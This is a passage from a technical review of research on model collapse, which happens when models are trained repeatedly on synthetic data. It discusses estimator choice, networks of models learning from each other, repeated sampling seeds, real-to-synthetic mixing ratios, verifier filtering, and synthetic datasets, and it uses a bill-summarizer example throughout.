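The choice of divisor in the variance estimate can affect whether a model counts as collapsed. With the unbiased estimate, which divides by n − 1, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point is tσ²/n after t rounds, so it grows without limit. With the maximum-likelihood estimate, which divides by n, the variance shrinks fast enough that this distance never exceeds σ². If collapse is defined as unlimited error, only the unbiased estimate leads to it, even though the maximum-likelihood estimate loses variance faster.

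Ott adds that, with the unbiased estimate, the distance grows without limit only when averaged over many runs. In any single run, it settles at a finite value with probability one. The average keeps growing because a few runs reach extremely large distances. A developer who runs one loop would learn more from the range of likely outcomes than from this average.

### Which scenarios are realistic

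Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming predictions depend on conditions that don't occur in practice. Companies that train large models from scratch keep their earlier data when they train a new one. They also use more data over time, filter it better, and mix new synthetic text with old and new human-written text. With these practices, Schaeffer and colleagues expect no catastrophic or unlimited rise in average error. They do expect models to lose some rare cases, but they don't know how many or how quickly.

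They also argue that total collapse would take far too long to matter. Suppose each round draws D samples from a list of possible outcomes and copies their proportions. They estimate that it would take, on average, about D times the entropy of the original distribution in rounds before only one outcome remained. The web contains around a quadrillion tokens, so by that estimate companies could train trillions of models before noticing the onset.

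The formula can't be right for high-entropy distributions. If you trace the samples in a late round back to the earlier samples they copy, they all lead to a single ancestor after about 2D rounds on average, however many outcomes there were at the start. But 2D is still enormous when D is a quadrillion, so the conclusion still holds.

The best objection is that these conditions describe training on the whole web, while a fine-tuning pipeline can easily violate them. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may leave out important settings other than pretraining. A fine-tuning dataset may have 5,000 samples instead of a quadrillion tokens, and a developer may discard older samples because a licence has expired, they contain private records, or a newer model writes better ones. Replacement is then a realistic description of the process.

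For such a developer, the survival of rare kinds of bill is a better measure than the time until total collapse. With 5,000 samples per round, it might take some 10,000 rounds before every sample is the same kind of bill. But a kind with only five examples is guaranteed only at least a 39% chance of surviving ten rounds, and the developer may have started the project to cover that kind. Losing it might raise the average error only slightly, so the developer could easily miss the loss.

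The argument against catastrophic collapse in web-scale training is convincing, at least for average error. For targeted fine-tuning, the most important definition of collapse is the loss of rare cases, and the evidence that accumulating data prevents this is much weaker. Ott's result that the variance stays above zero is encouraging, but a distribution can lose a small group even while its variance stays well above zero. There is a separate dispute about how much harm a constant share of synthetic data does, and some theorists argue that even a tiny share can stop models from improving.

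### Models that learn from one another

These studies all follow a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's output. Companies also train their models on web text generated by other companies' models, often unintentionally. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) pointed out that researchers had hardly examined the long-term effects of this practice.

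*When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) describes exchanges of training data as a network, with an arrow from each source of data to each model that learns from it. A source with no incoming arrows, which can be a supply of real data or a model that has stopped training, is stable. A model is an unstable source if it keeps training but no chain of arrows reaches it from any stable source.

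They compare each model's error with that of the same kind of model trained on an equal amount of real data. A model has collapsed if the ratio of the two errors grows without limit over the rounds. For linear regression and a broad class of other statistical models, they prove that a model collapses if and only if it is an unstable source or learns from one, directly or through other models.

In one example, three models learn only from each other and therefore collapse. A fourth model trains mostly on real data but also on the output of one of the three, and it collapses too. In another example, a frozen model supplies data to four others, directly or indirectly, and none of them collapses. When the frozen model starts learning from one of the four, that single change removes the network's stable source and all five collapse, even though one of them still receives real data.

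In a fine-tuning pipeline, the risk of this kind of collapse depends on whether the teacher model is fixed or is also trained on its students' output. A fixed teacher is a stable source of data, so its students don't collapse in this way, no matter how many rounds they train. If a company updates the teacher on the students' output, it removes that protection unless the training data also includes another stable source. A company could do this unknowingly by training the teacher on web text that users had produced with the students.

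Results can be stable across rounds and still be inaccurate. For example, if a frozen teacher always reports the struck-out sum in an amended bill, its students may make the same mistake in every round. Wu and colleagues don't count this as collapse because the error doesn't grow.

The theorem also describes the limit of infinitely many rounds, and the effect can stay small for a long time. Suppose a regression model takes 90% of its data from real sources and 10% from an unstable model whose error grows as it does under replacement. The unstable model's mistakes move the fit by about a tenth of their size, so they add about 1% of that model's squared error. This adds about a tenth of the first-round error after ten rounds, and it takes roughly 100 rounds to add as much as the first-round error itself. A developer who plans three rounds therefore has little to worry about from such a source,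 even though the regression model counts as one that will collapse.

### Random numbers that repeat

The theory assumes that each round draws a fresh random sample. Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, found that generation software can violate this assumption, and that collapse is then much faster.

The experiments used vLLM, a program for running language models efficiently. At each step, vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary and picks the token with the highest ratio p/q, where p is the token's probability. Over many independent draws, it picks each token in proportion to its probability. A number called the seed determines the sequence of draws. If a developer sets one seed for a whole batch, every request gets the same draws at the same step, so a token with a very small q gets picked in many unrelated texts.

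For a token with probability p and draw q, the expected share of texts in which it wins is

exp(−q(1 − p)/p)

A token with a probability of 20% and a draw of 0.1 wins in about 67% of texts. Suppose fine-tuning on these texts raises the token's probability to 67%. If the next generation uses the same seed, the draw is again 0.1, and the token wins in 95% of texts. With a new draw, it would win in 67% of texts on average, so the sampling error would have no consistent direction.

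Liu and Han separated the effect of sharing draws within a batch from the effect of repeating them in every generation. In each generation, a model continued 4,200 openings of Wikipedia paragraphs. A filter kept 2,100 of the continuations, and a fresh copy of the base model trained on them. The table shows the percentage of four-word sequences that were unique after three generations. This percentage was at least 98% at the start in every case.

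| Same draws for the whole batch | Same draws in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 15.2 | 5.1 |
| Yes | No | 95.5 | 98.1 |
| No | Yes | 99.8 | 99.9 |
| No | No | 99.9 | 100.0 |

The rapid loss occurred only when both kinds of repetition were present. It affected seven models from five families, and the models' scores fell to between 4.5% and 38%. Giving each request its own seed prevented the loss in all seven. Changing the shared seed in every generation was less reliable. In two of the three longer runs, one phrase still spread by the eighth generation, reaching 15% of the texts in one run and 30% in the other.

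Changing the seeds only partly reversed the damage. When Liu and Han gave each request its own seed after three generations of repeated draws, StableLM-2-1.6B recovered much of its variety, with a score of 82%. But 46% of its texts still opened with the phrase that had filled every text under the shared seed. Training had changed the model's weights to favor a phrase that the random numbers had first produced by chance.

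This can't explain the result of Shumailov and colleagues, since ordinary beam search doesn't use random draws, but it may have affected other work. Liu and Han examined data that Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues released with a 2025 study of model collapse. A script had generated the data by sending 64 identical prompts at a time, all with the same random seed. In one round of the data from Gemma-2-27B, three quarters of the rows were texts that occurred 54 to 60 times each. Liu and Han don't claim to know how much the repetition influenced the study's results.

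Using the same seed for every request can harm a dataset even without repeated training. Before any training, 6% to 9% of the texts from five of the models began with the same three words as another text, compared with at most 0.3% when each request had its own seed. A developer who sends the same request for a bill many times with one seed could get exact copies. One line of code that gives each request a different seed fixes this.

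Most of these experiments used one run per setting and models of one to four billion parameters. The effect disappeared at a temperature of 0.7 in the two models tested, so it depends on the sampling settings as well as the seed.

Using separate seeds did not reliably prevent collapse. Five of the eight models Liu and Han tested changed slowly, and their perplexity was moderately higher after three generations. The other three became incoherent. Granite-3.3-2B produced jumbled words in the second generation and strings of brackets and punctuation in the third, while its score for unique sequences stayed near 100%. The problem was visible in the models' perplexity and would have been clear from reading a few of the texts.

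## Mixing synthetic data with curated real data

Keeping real data in the training set is the most common protection against model collapse. Developers still have to decide how much to keep, and whether to train the student on it after the synthetic data or mix the two. Because people have to write or collect real samples, another question is whether a verifier could replace those samples. Real samples also need to be filtered, since adding unfiltered real reports to GoalCover's synthetic ones lowered the student's score.

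### Why a small synthetic share can limit accuracy

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) argues that more training data eventually stops helping if a fixed share of it is synthetic. The paper analyses a linear regression in which the real data follows the coefficients w₁ and the synthetic data follows w₂, with δ = w₂ − w₁. The model is trained on a random mix in which a share p is synthetic, and is tested only on real data.

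With enough samples the random noise averages out, and the fit settles at the weighted average of the two sets of coefficients:

w = (1 − p)w₁ + p·w₂ = w₁ + pδ

If the inputs are independent and have a variance of 1, the remaining squared error is

p²‖δ‖²

More data in the same proportions can't lower this floor, but its height depends strongly on p. With 1% synthetic data, it is only a ten-thousandth of the error from purely synthetic training. The claim that even 1% can cause strong collapse is correct by this definition because the floor remains, but a developer with a few thousand samples would probably never notice the effect.

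When real data is scarce, mixing can even help. Suppose 1,000 real samples alone give a squared error of 0.1, all of it from noise, and ‖δ‖² is also 0.1. Adding synthetic samples until they make up a share p of the total gives an error of roughly

0.1(1 − p) + 0.1p²

The error is lowest, at 0.075, when half the data is synthetic, and rises to 0.091 at 90% synthetic. If ‖δ‖² were 1 instead, the best mix would be 5% synthetic, and the error would fall only to 0.0975. The best ratio therefore depends on how large the teacher's bias is compared with the noise in the real data.

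The theory assumes the teacher's bias stays the same however much it writes, which fits systematic mistakes but not random slips, which average out. It also assumes nobody filters the synthetic samples. Giving synthetic samples less weight lowers the floor but removes it only if their share of the total weight shrinks to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues count any data that differs systematically from the test data as synthetic, so badly chosen human samples would also create a floor. They report that experiments with GPT-2 on simple generated stories agree with the theory.

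### One outside sample per round

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025), in *Lost in Retraining*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that a single outside data point can prevent collapse, however much synthetic data it is mixed with. They studied exponential families, a class of statistical models that includes the Poisson distribution. In each round, they fitted the model to a mix of samples from the previous fit and samples from outside, so the "single data point" is one outside sample per round, not one in total.

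The Poisson distribution describes counts, such as the number of monetary amounts in a bill. Without outside samples, some round will eventually contain only zeros. The fitted mean is then zero, and every later model generates only zeros. With outside samples, a fitted mean of θ leads on average to

θ′ = (Mθ + mμ) / (M + m)

where μ is the true mean. The outside samples keep pulling the model back towards the truth, so it can recover even from zero. But every round also adds random error, and in the long run the fitted mean varies around μ with a variance of

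μ / (2m)

This variance doesn't depend on M. If bills contain four amounts on average and each round includes one outside bill, the standard deviation is about 1.4, whether there are 1,000 synthetic bills or a billion. Fitting the model once to two real bills would give the same accuracy. The outside sample prevents the model from degenerating, but the synthetic samples don't improve its long-run accuracy.

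The two results are compatible because the papers define collapse differently. Jangjoo and colleagues say a model has collapsed when it can produce only a few outputs and can't recover, while Dohmatob and colleagues say it has collapsed when more data no longer reduces its error. A model that gets one outside sample per round avoids the loss of variety but still has an error that no amount of synthetic data removes.

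King's College London, in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026), announced the publication of this work in Physical Review Letters and said that one data point prevents collapse "in all cases". According to the paper, however, the effect depends on the model and the source of the outside data. The university also said that a prior belief built into the training prevents collapse. This worked for a simple model of magnetism, but in the Poisson example the mean still fell to zero with the prior alone. The group has similar evidence for restricted Boltzmann machines, which are simple neural networks, and hopes to test larger ones.

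One random real sample per round would do little to teach a rare capability. If 1% of real bills cancel part of an earlier sum, such a bill would appear about once in 100 rounds, as one sample among thousands. A developer who can get only a few real samples should choose ones that cover the cases the student needs.

### How the share of real data affects repeated training

Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, calculated the error for shares between these extremes. Their simplified language model estimates the probability of each possible next token by counting. Each round uses n samples, of which a share α is fresh real data and the rest comes from the previous model. If R₀ is the expected squared error after training on n real samples, the error eventually settles at

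R = R₀ / (1 − (1 − 1/n)(1 − α)²)

For 5,000 samples per round, this gives:

| Fresh real data in each round | Long-run error as a multiple of R₀ |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5,000 |
| 1% | 49.8 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 25% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 1.33 |
| 75% | 1.07 |

When 25% of the samples are real, a model trained on only those 1,250 samples would have an error of 4R₀. Adding 3,750 samples from the previous model lowers the error to 2.3R₀, because that model retains some of what it learned from earlier real data. Keeping the earlier real samples would preserve this information better, so the synthetic samples are useful mainly when a developer has to delete the real ones.

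If the number of samples grows without limit over the rounds, the error goes to zero for any fixed share of real data above zero. Each model in this loop generates the data for the next, so the synthetic data improves along with the models. By contrast, the error floor that Dohmatob and colleagues found appears when the bias of the synthetic data never shrinks. A developer who uses the same outside teacher throughout is closer to this second case.

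### Radiology reports with different shares of real data

He, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, tested several mixes of real and synthetic chest X-ray reports. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on 5,000 real reports, had it write new ones, and continued for four rounds. Each round started from the original GPT-2 weights and used 5,000 reports in total, with the real ones redrawn from the original collection. The table shows the final models' perplexity on real reports (lower is better). The model trained only on real reports scored about 5.4.

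| Real reports in each round | Perplexity on real reports |
|---|---|
| 0% | 211.5 |
| 25% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 6.8 |
| 75% | 6.2 |

By this measure, a quarter of real data prevented most of the damage. But the reports that the models wrote still lost most of their vocabulary. The final model used 62 different words without real data and 43 with 25% real data. The original model used thousands, though the paper gives both 3,611 and 6,025 as the count. A model can therefore predict real reports fairly well and still write much the same report every time. A developer who checked only perplexity might choose such a model as the next teacher.

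The sampling settings may explain part of this. The researchers generated reports at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely text. Suppose a model gives one stock report a probability of 75% and 25 varied reports 1% each. If we treat each report as a single choice, that temperature cuts the varied reports' combined share from 25% to about 5%. The real reports restore variety to the training set in each round, but the sampling removes much of it from the model's output.

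The researchers suggest that at least 50% to 75% of the data may have to be real. The experiment doesn't establish a threshold, because the perplexities for 25%, 50% and 75% real data are close together and the reported spread for 25% alone is ±5.2. The best share also depended on the measure. In a parallel experiment with X-ray images, 75% real data best preserved the range of patients' ages, but 50% best preserved the balance of men and women.

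The experiment also lacks a model trained on only the 1,250 real reports in the 25% mix. Without this control, we can't tell whether the synthetic reports added anything. All the mixtures did worse than the original model, which was trained on 5,000 real reports. The researchers also tested a newer eight-billion-parameter model, but only in a loop without real data.

Increasing the training set to 25,000 synthetic reports by the fourth round didn't improve perplexity, which was 346.6 compared with the original 211.5. The researchers conclude that the extra data accelerated the damage, but the spread around the original figure was ±209, so the difference could be due to chance.

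Selecting the samples helped somewhat. With 25% real data, the researchers kept the synthetic reports that most resembled real ones and favoured real reports far from the average. The final vocabulary rose from 43 words to 93, while perplexity hardly changed. The researchers changed both selections at once, so the gain may have come mainly from the unusual real reports.

### Synthetic data first, real data last

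*Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Li and Zou, 2026) examines whether strong model collapse depends on the order of training. As in Dohmatob and colleagues' work, the real and synthetic data have the same kind of inputs, but their coefficients differ by δ. The model trains on each sample once and updates its coefficients after each one. If the real and synthetic samples are in random order, the error has a floor proportional to p²‖δ‖². If the model trains on all the synthetic data before the real data, the floor disappears, even with the same proportions of each.

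The floor disappears because each real sample pulls the coefficients back towards their real values. With a constant learning rate γ, the bias that remains in one coefficient after N real samples is on average

(1 − γλ)ᴺ · δ

where λ is the average squared size of the corresponding input. With γ = 0.01, λ = 1 and N = 500, less than 1% of the bias remains. In a shuffled mix with equal shares, half of it would remain.

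The correction is much slower for rare inputs. If λ is 0.01, about 95% of the bias remains after the same 500 real samples. Finishing with real data therefore corrects common patterns but leaves rare ones almost as the model learned them from synthetic data. This helps if the teacher demonstrated a rare skill correctly and hurts if it made a systematic mistake. For the bill summarizer, the final stage would need enough real bills with amended amounts to correct the teacher's errors about them.

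Removing the floor doesn't guarantee that the synthetic stage helps. Li and Zou prove that it helps only if it gives the real stage a better starting point, judged only by the error that the real stage can't remove. With a single coefficient, this means comparing the expected squared error of the two starting points. Suppose the true value is 1 and synthetic training leads to 0.8 on average, with a variance of 0.01. The expected squared error is then 0.2² + 0.01 = 0.05. Synthetic training therefore helps a model that started at 0, where the error is 1, but harms one that started at 0.9, where the error is 0.01. Fine-tuning starts from a model that already knows a good deal, so the synthetic stage could realistically do harm.

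Evidence from language models is only indirect. The radiology experiment mixed its data in every round, so it doesn't test the order. Research on forgetting supports the mechanism, since later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier. But Wu, Tam and colleagues found that fine-tuning on human answers made students worse even at the target task, at least with the usual training settings, so a final stage of human data could erase the skill the synthetic data was meant to teach. To find out which order works better for a particular student, a developer would have to train it on the same samples in both orders and compare the results with training on the real samples alone.

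### Why selection can beat generation

A model trained on its own unfiltered answers can be expected, at best, to reproduce the same mix of right and wrong answers. A verifier can improve this mix even if it can't write answers itself, because it only has to recognize the better ones.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. Then 69% of the accepted answers are right. If the next model learns from them to be right 69% of the time, and the same verifier filters its answers, 77% of the accepted ones will be right. Each round multiplies the ratio of right to wrong answers by 1.5, even though the verifier accepts most of the wrong ones.

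*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) tested selection on arithmetic with a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Without verification, the new model did worse than the generator that produced its data, even with 10 million samples, 50 times as many as in the generator's original training set. Results improved steadily with better verification. The new model overtook the generator when verifier quality reached about 0.6, on a scale where 0.5 is random selection and 1 is a perfect verifier.

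A mediocre verifier can therefore be good enough, but arithmetic is a favourable case because every answer has an exact value. The paper's theory also assumes that errors are random, so it doesn't cover mistakes that a verifier always misses.

### Where a biased verifier leads

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, worked out what happens to a model when a biased verifier filters its data round after round. They again used linear regression. The verifier has its own estimate θ꜀ of the true coefficients, which they call its knowledge center, and it accepts a synthetic sample (x, y) if

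|y − x·θ꜀| ≤ r‖x‖ + σ꜀

where a smaller r makes the verifier stricter and σ꜀ allows for noise. Yi and colleagues prove that the model converges to θ꜀, not to the truth, provided the number of accepted samples grows without limit. A stricter verifier only gets it there faster.

For example, suppose the true coefficient is 1, the verifier's estimate is 0.9, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 1.2 moves to 1.05, 0.975, 0.94 and so on towards 0.9. Its error falls from 0.2 to 0.05 and then 0.025, but then rises towards 0.1. A developer who tested only the first two rounds would expect further improvement. The same verifier can also help a weak model and harm a strong one. A model that starts at 0.4 improves in every round, while one that starts at 0.98 gets worse.

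In an experiment with handwritten digits, an image generator started with 500 real images. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's new images of each digit. The generator's best score for distance from real images, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without a verifier, the images degraded severely. With verifiers trained on fewer real images, the results plateaued early or got worse.

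The strongest verifier was trained on all 60,000 real images. Yi and colleagues also had a small language model, SmolLM2-135M, summarize news articles for 15 rounds. They kept the 12.5% of summaries that shared the most words with human-written ones. The model improved at first and then levelled off, while a version without selection made no real progress. This verification required a human summary of every article, and a developer who had those could simply train on them.

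Both experiments used the real data to build the verifier instead of to train the model. This can be worthwhile if a developer can use the real samples for checking but not for training, or if someone else has already built the verifier. Verification can replace real samples more fully when the rules of the task provide the information needed to check an answer, as in arithmetic or programs with good tests.

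A model that verifies its own output has no such outside source. In the regression example, the verifier's estimate would be the model's own, so filtering would not bring that estimate closer to the truth. Bakshi and Chakraborty also prove that a round of training can't improve the estimate without fresh information from the real distribution. A model's confidence can be especially misleading. After four rounds without real data, the radiology model had a perplexity of 1.08 on its own reports and 211.5 on real ones, so selecting the reports it was most confident in would have kept the stock phrases. Self-verification works only if the model's scores continue to separate good samples from bad ones as its output changes. This is most plausible where checking is much easier than answering, as when a model checks a factorization by multiplying the factors.

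Even good verification can reduce variety. Yi and colleagues cite a proof that repeatedly selecting the samples people prefer leads to a model that produces only the highest-rated kind of sample. Their own digit verifier rejected images of hard-to-draw variants more often. Real examples of rare cases may therefore be worth keeping even when a verifier judges every sample correctly.

### Adding synthetic instructions to human data

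*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* shows how these ideas work in fine-tuning. Its method, KITE, keeps all the human data and adds a new synthetic set each round without discarding earlier ones. Each round starts again from the original model and fine-tunes it on all the data collected so far.

The student writes the new questions itself, aiming at the skills that the DINA diagnosis found weak. To avoid its favourite phrasings, it chooses each token v with a probability proportional to

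p(v) · rank(v)^a

where the most likely token has rank 1 and a controls how much the less likely ones gain. The student then answers each question several times, and the program measures how much the answers differ in meaning, giving more weight to the likelier ones. It keeps questions in the middle of the range. If all the answers agree, the question probably has little to teach, and if they differ wildly, it may be beyond the student. A stronger model, gpt-5-mini, supplies the checked answers for training.

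The measure of disagreement divides the distances between a question's answers by their own median, so several close paraphrases can score as high as several unrelated answers. Despite this weakness, Llama-3-8B averaged 45.2 with this measure and 43.9 with uncertainty about individual tokens.

The table shows average accuracy on four reasoning tests after five rounds. Self-Instruct generates questions without a diagnosis. CDS, an earlier method, uses a diagnosis but doesn't select questions by uncertainty. All three synthetic methods also include the human data.

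| Student | Before training | Human data only | Self-Instruct | CDS | KITE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 71.1 | 71.9 | 71.5 | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.0 | 60.9 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.3 | 47.5 | 46.7 | 47.6 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 43.5 | 44.6 | 43.9 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 57.2 | 58.5 | 57.6 | 58.4 | 59.2 |

Every student model did worse when trained on human data plus Self-Instruct data than on human data alone. Keeping the human data prevented a collapse but didn't make the synthetic data useful. The paper gives a possible reason. In its experiment with Llama-3-8B on school mathematics, untargeted synthetic data strengthened skills the model already had, such as solving problems about money, and weakened those it was poor at, such as algebra.

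KITE beats human data alone by 0.7 to 1.0 points, a small advantage but consistent across the five students. Each result is an average over three runs. Both the diagnosis and the selection seem necessary. CDS, which uses a diagnosis but no selection, did about as well as human data alone. Llama-3-8B trained with KITE's selection but without its diagnosis averaged 43.2, slightly below its score before training.

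Another baseline, ToEdit, changes individual tokens in existing data. Its scores match those for human data to two decimal places in 16 of 20 cases, which is very unlikely for separately trained models unless the edits changed almost nothing. This casts doubt on the comparison with ToEdit but not on the others.

In a longer run with Llama-3.2-3B, scores rose on every test through nine rounds, with smaller gains towards the end. gpt-5-mini corrects the answers in every round, so the paper doesn't present this as pure self-improvement. KITE has three protections: human data, a fixed outside verifier, and questions aimed at diagnosed gaps. The ablation shows that the targeted questions matter, but no experiment removes the human data or the verifier, so their contributions are unknown.

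### Training without real text in the mix

*It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a dataset of almost 80 billion synthetic tokens, and a family of small language models trained on it from scratch in a single stage, with no separate fine-tuning. The paper appears to show that a model needs no real training data.

The largest part of the dataset comes from real text. Its main seeds are 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from lists of important topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The developers added specialized articles on law, medicine and chemistry to fill gaps they found while testing early versions. Another 3,727 pages, mainly recipes and practical advice, came from Wikibooks. A model based on Gemma-3-12B wrote questions about each passage, varying features such as difficulty, style and the supposed user. Another model, given the same passage, wrote the reasoning and answers.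 Both models were trained on examples written by a much larger model.

To measure the effect of the data, the developers trained three identical 600-million-parameter models, one on SYNTH, one on English Wikipedia, and one on educational web documents. The Wikipedia and web models also had brief fine-tuning so that they could answer questions in the required format. The SYNTH model scored 16 to 17 points higher than the other two on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 points higher on open-ended ones.

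The comparison with Wikipedia is the most informative because both models drew on much the same source. Turning articles into questions, reasoning and answers evidently made the articles far more useful for training a small model. Some of the advantage must also come from the larger models used to train the generators, because those larger models were trained on enormous amounts of human text. The Wikipedia model got such help only from its brief fine-tuning.

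The recipe therefore shows that the student doesn't have to train on real text directly, but not that the whole process can do without real text. The paper says that the real seeds and the variety of tasks limit model collapse "by construction", but it covers only one generation of models, so it doesn't test this. A later generation could lose variety if SYNTH models replaced the original teachers, even with the same Wikipedia articles as seeds. In a related radiology experiment, He, Xiang and colleagues gave every generation the same real X-ray images and replaced only the reports. By the fourth round, fewer than 1% of the reports were unique.

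The SYNTH models did well on tests of truthfulness but poorly on some tests of broad web knowledge. The paper attributes the poor results to the limited range of seed sources. A developer could build the bill summarizer's entire training set the same way, putting real bills in the teacher's prompts and training only on the synthetic samples. The real bills would still need to include the unusual amendments, and the developer would need other real bills to test the summarizer.
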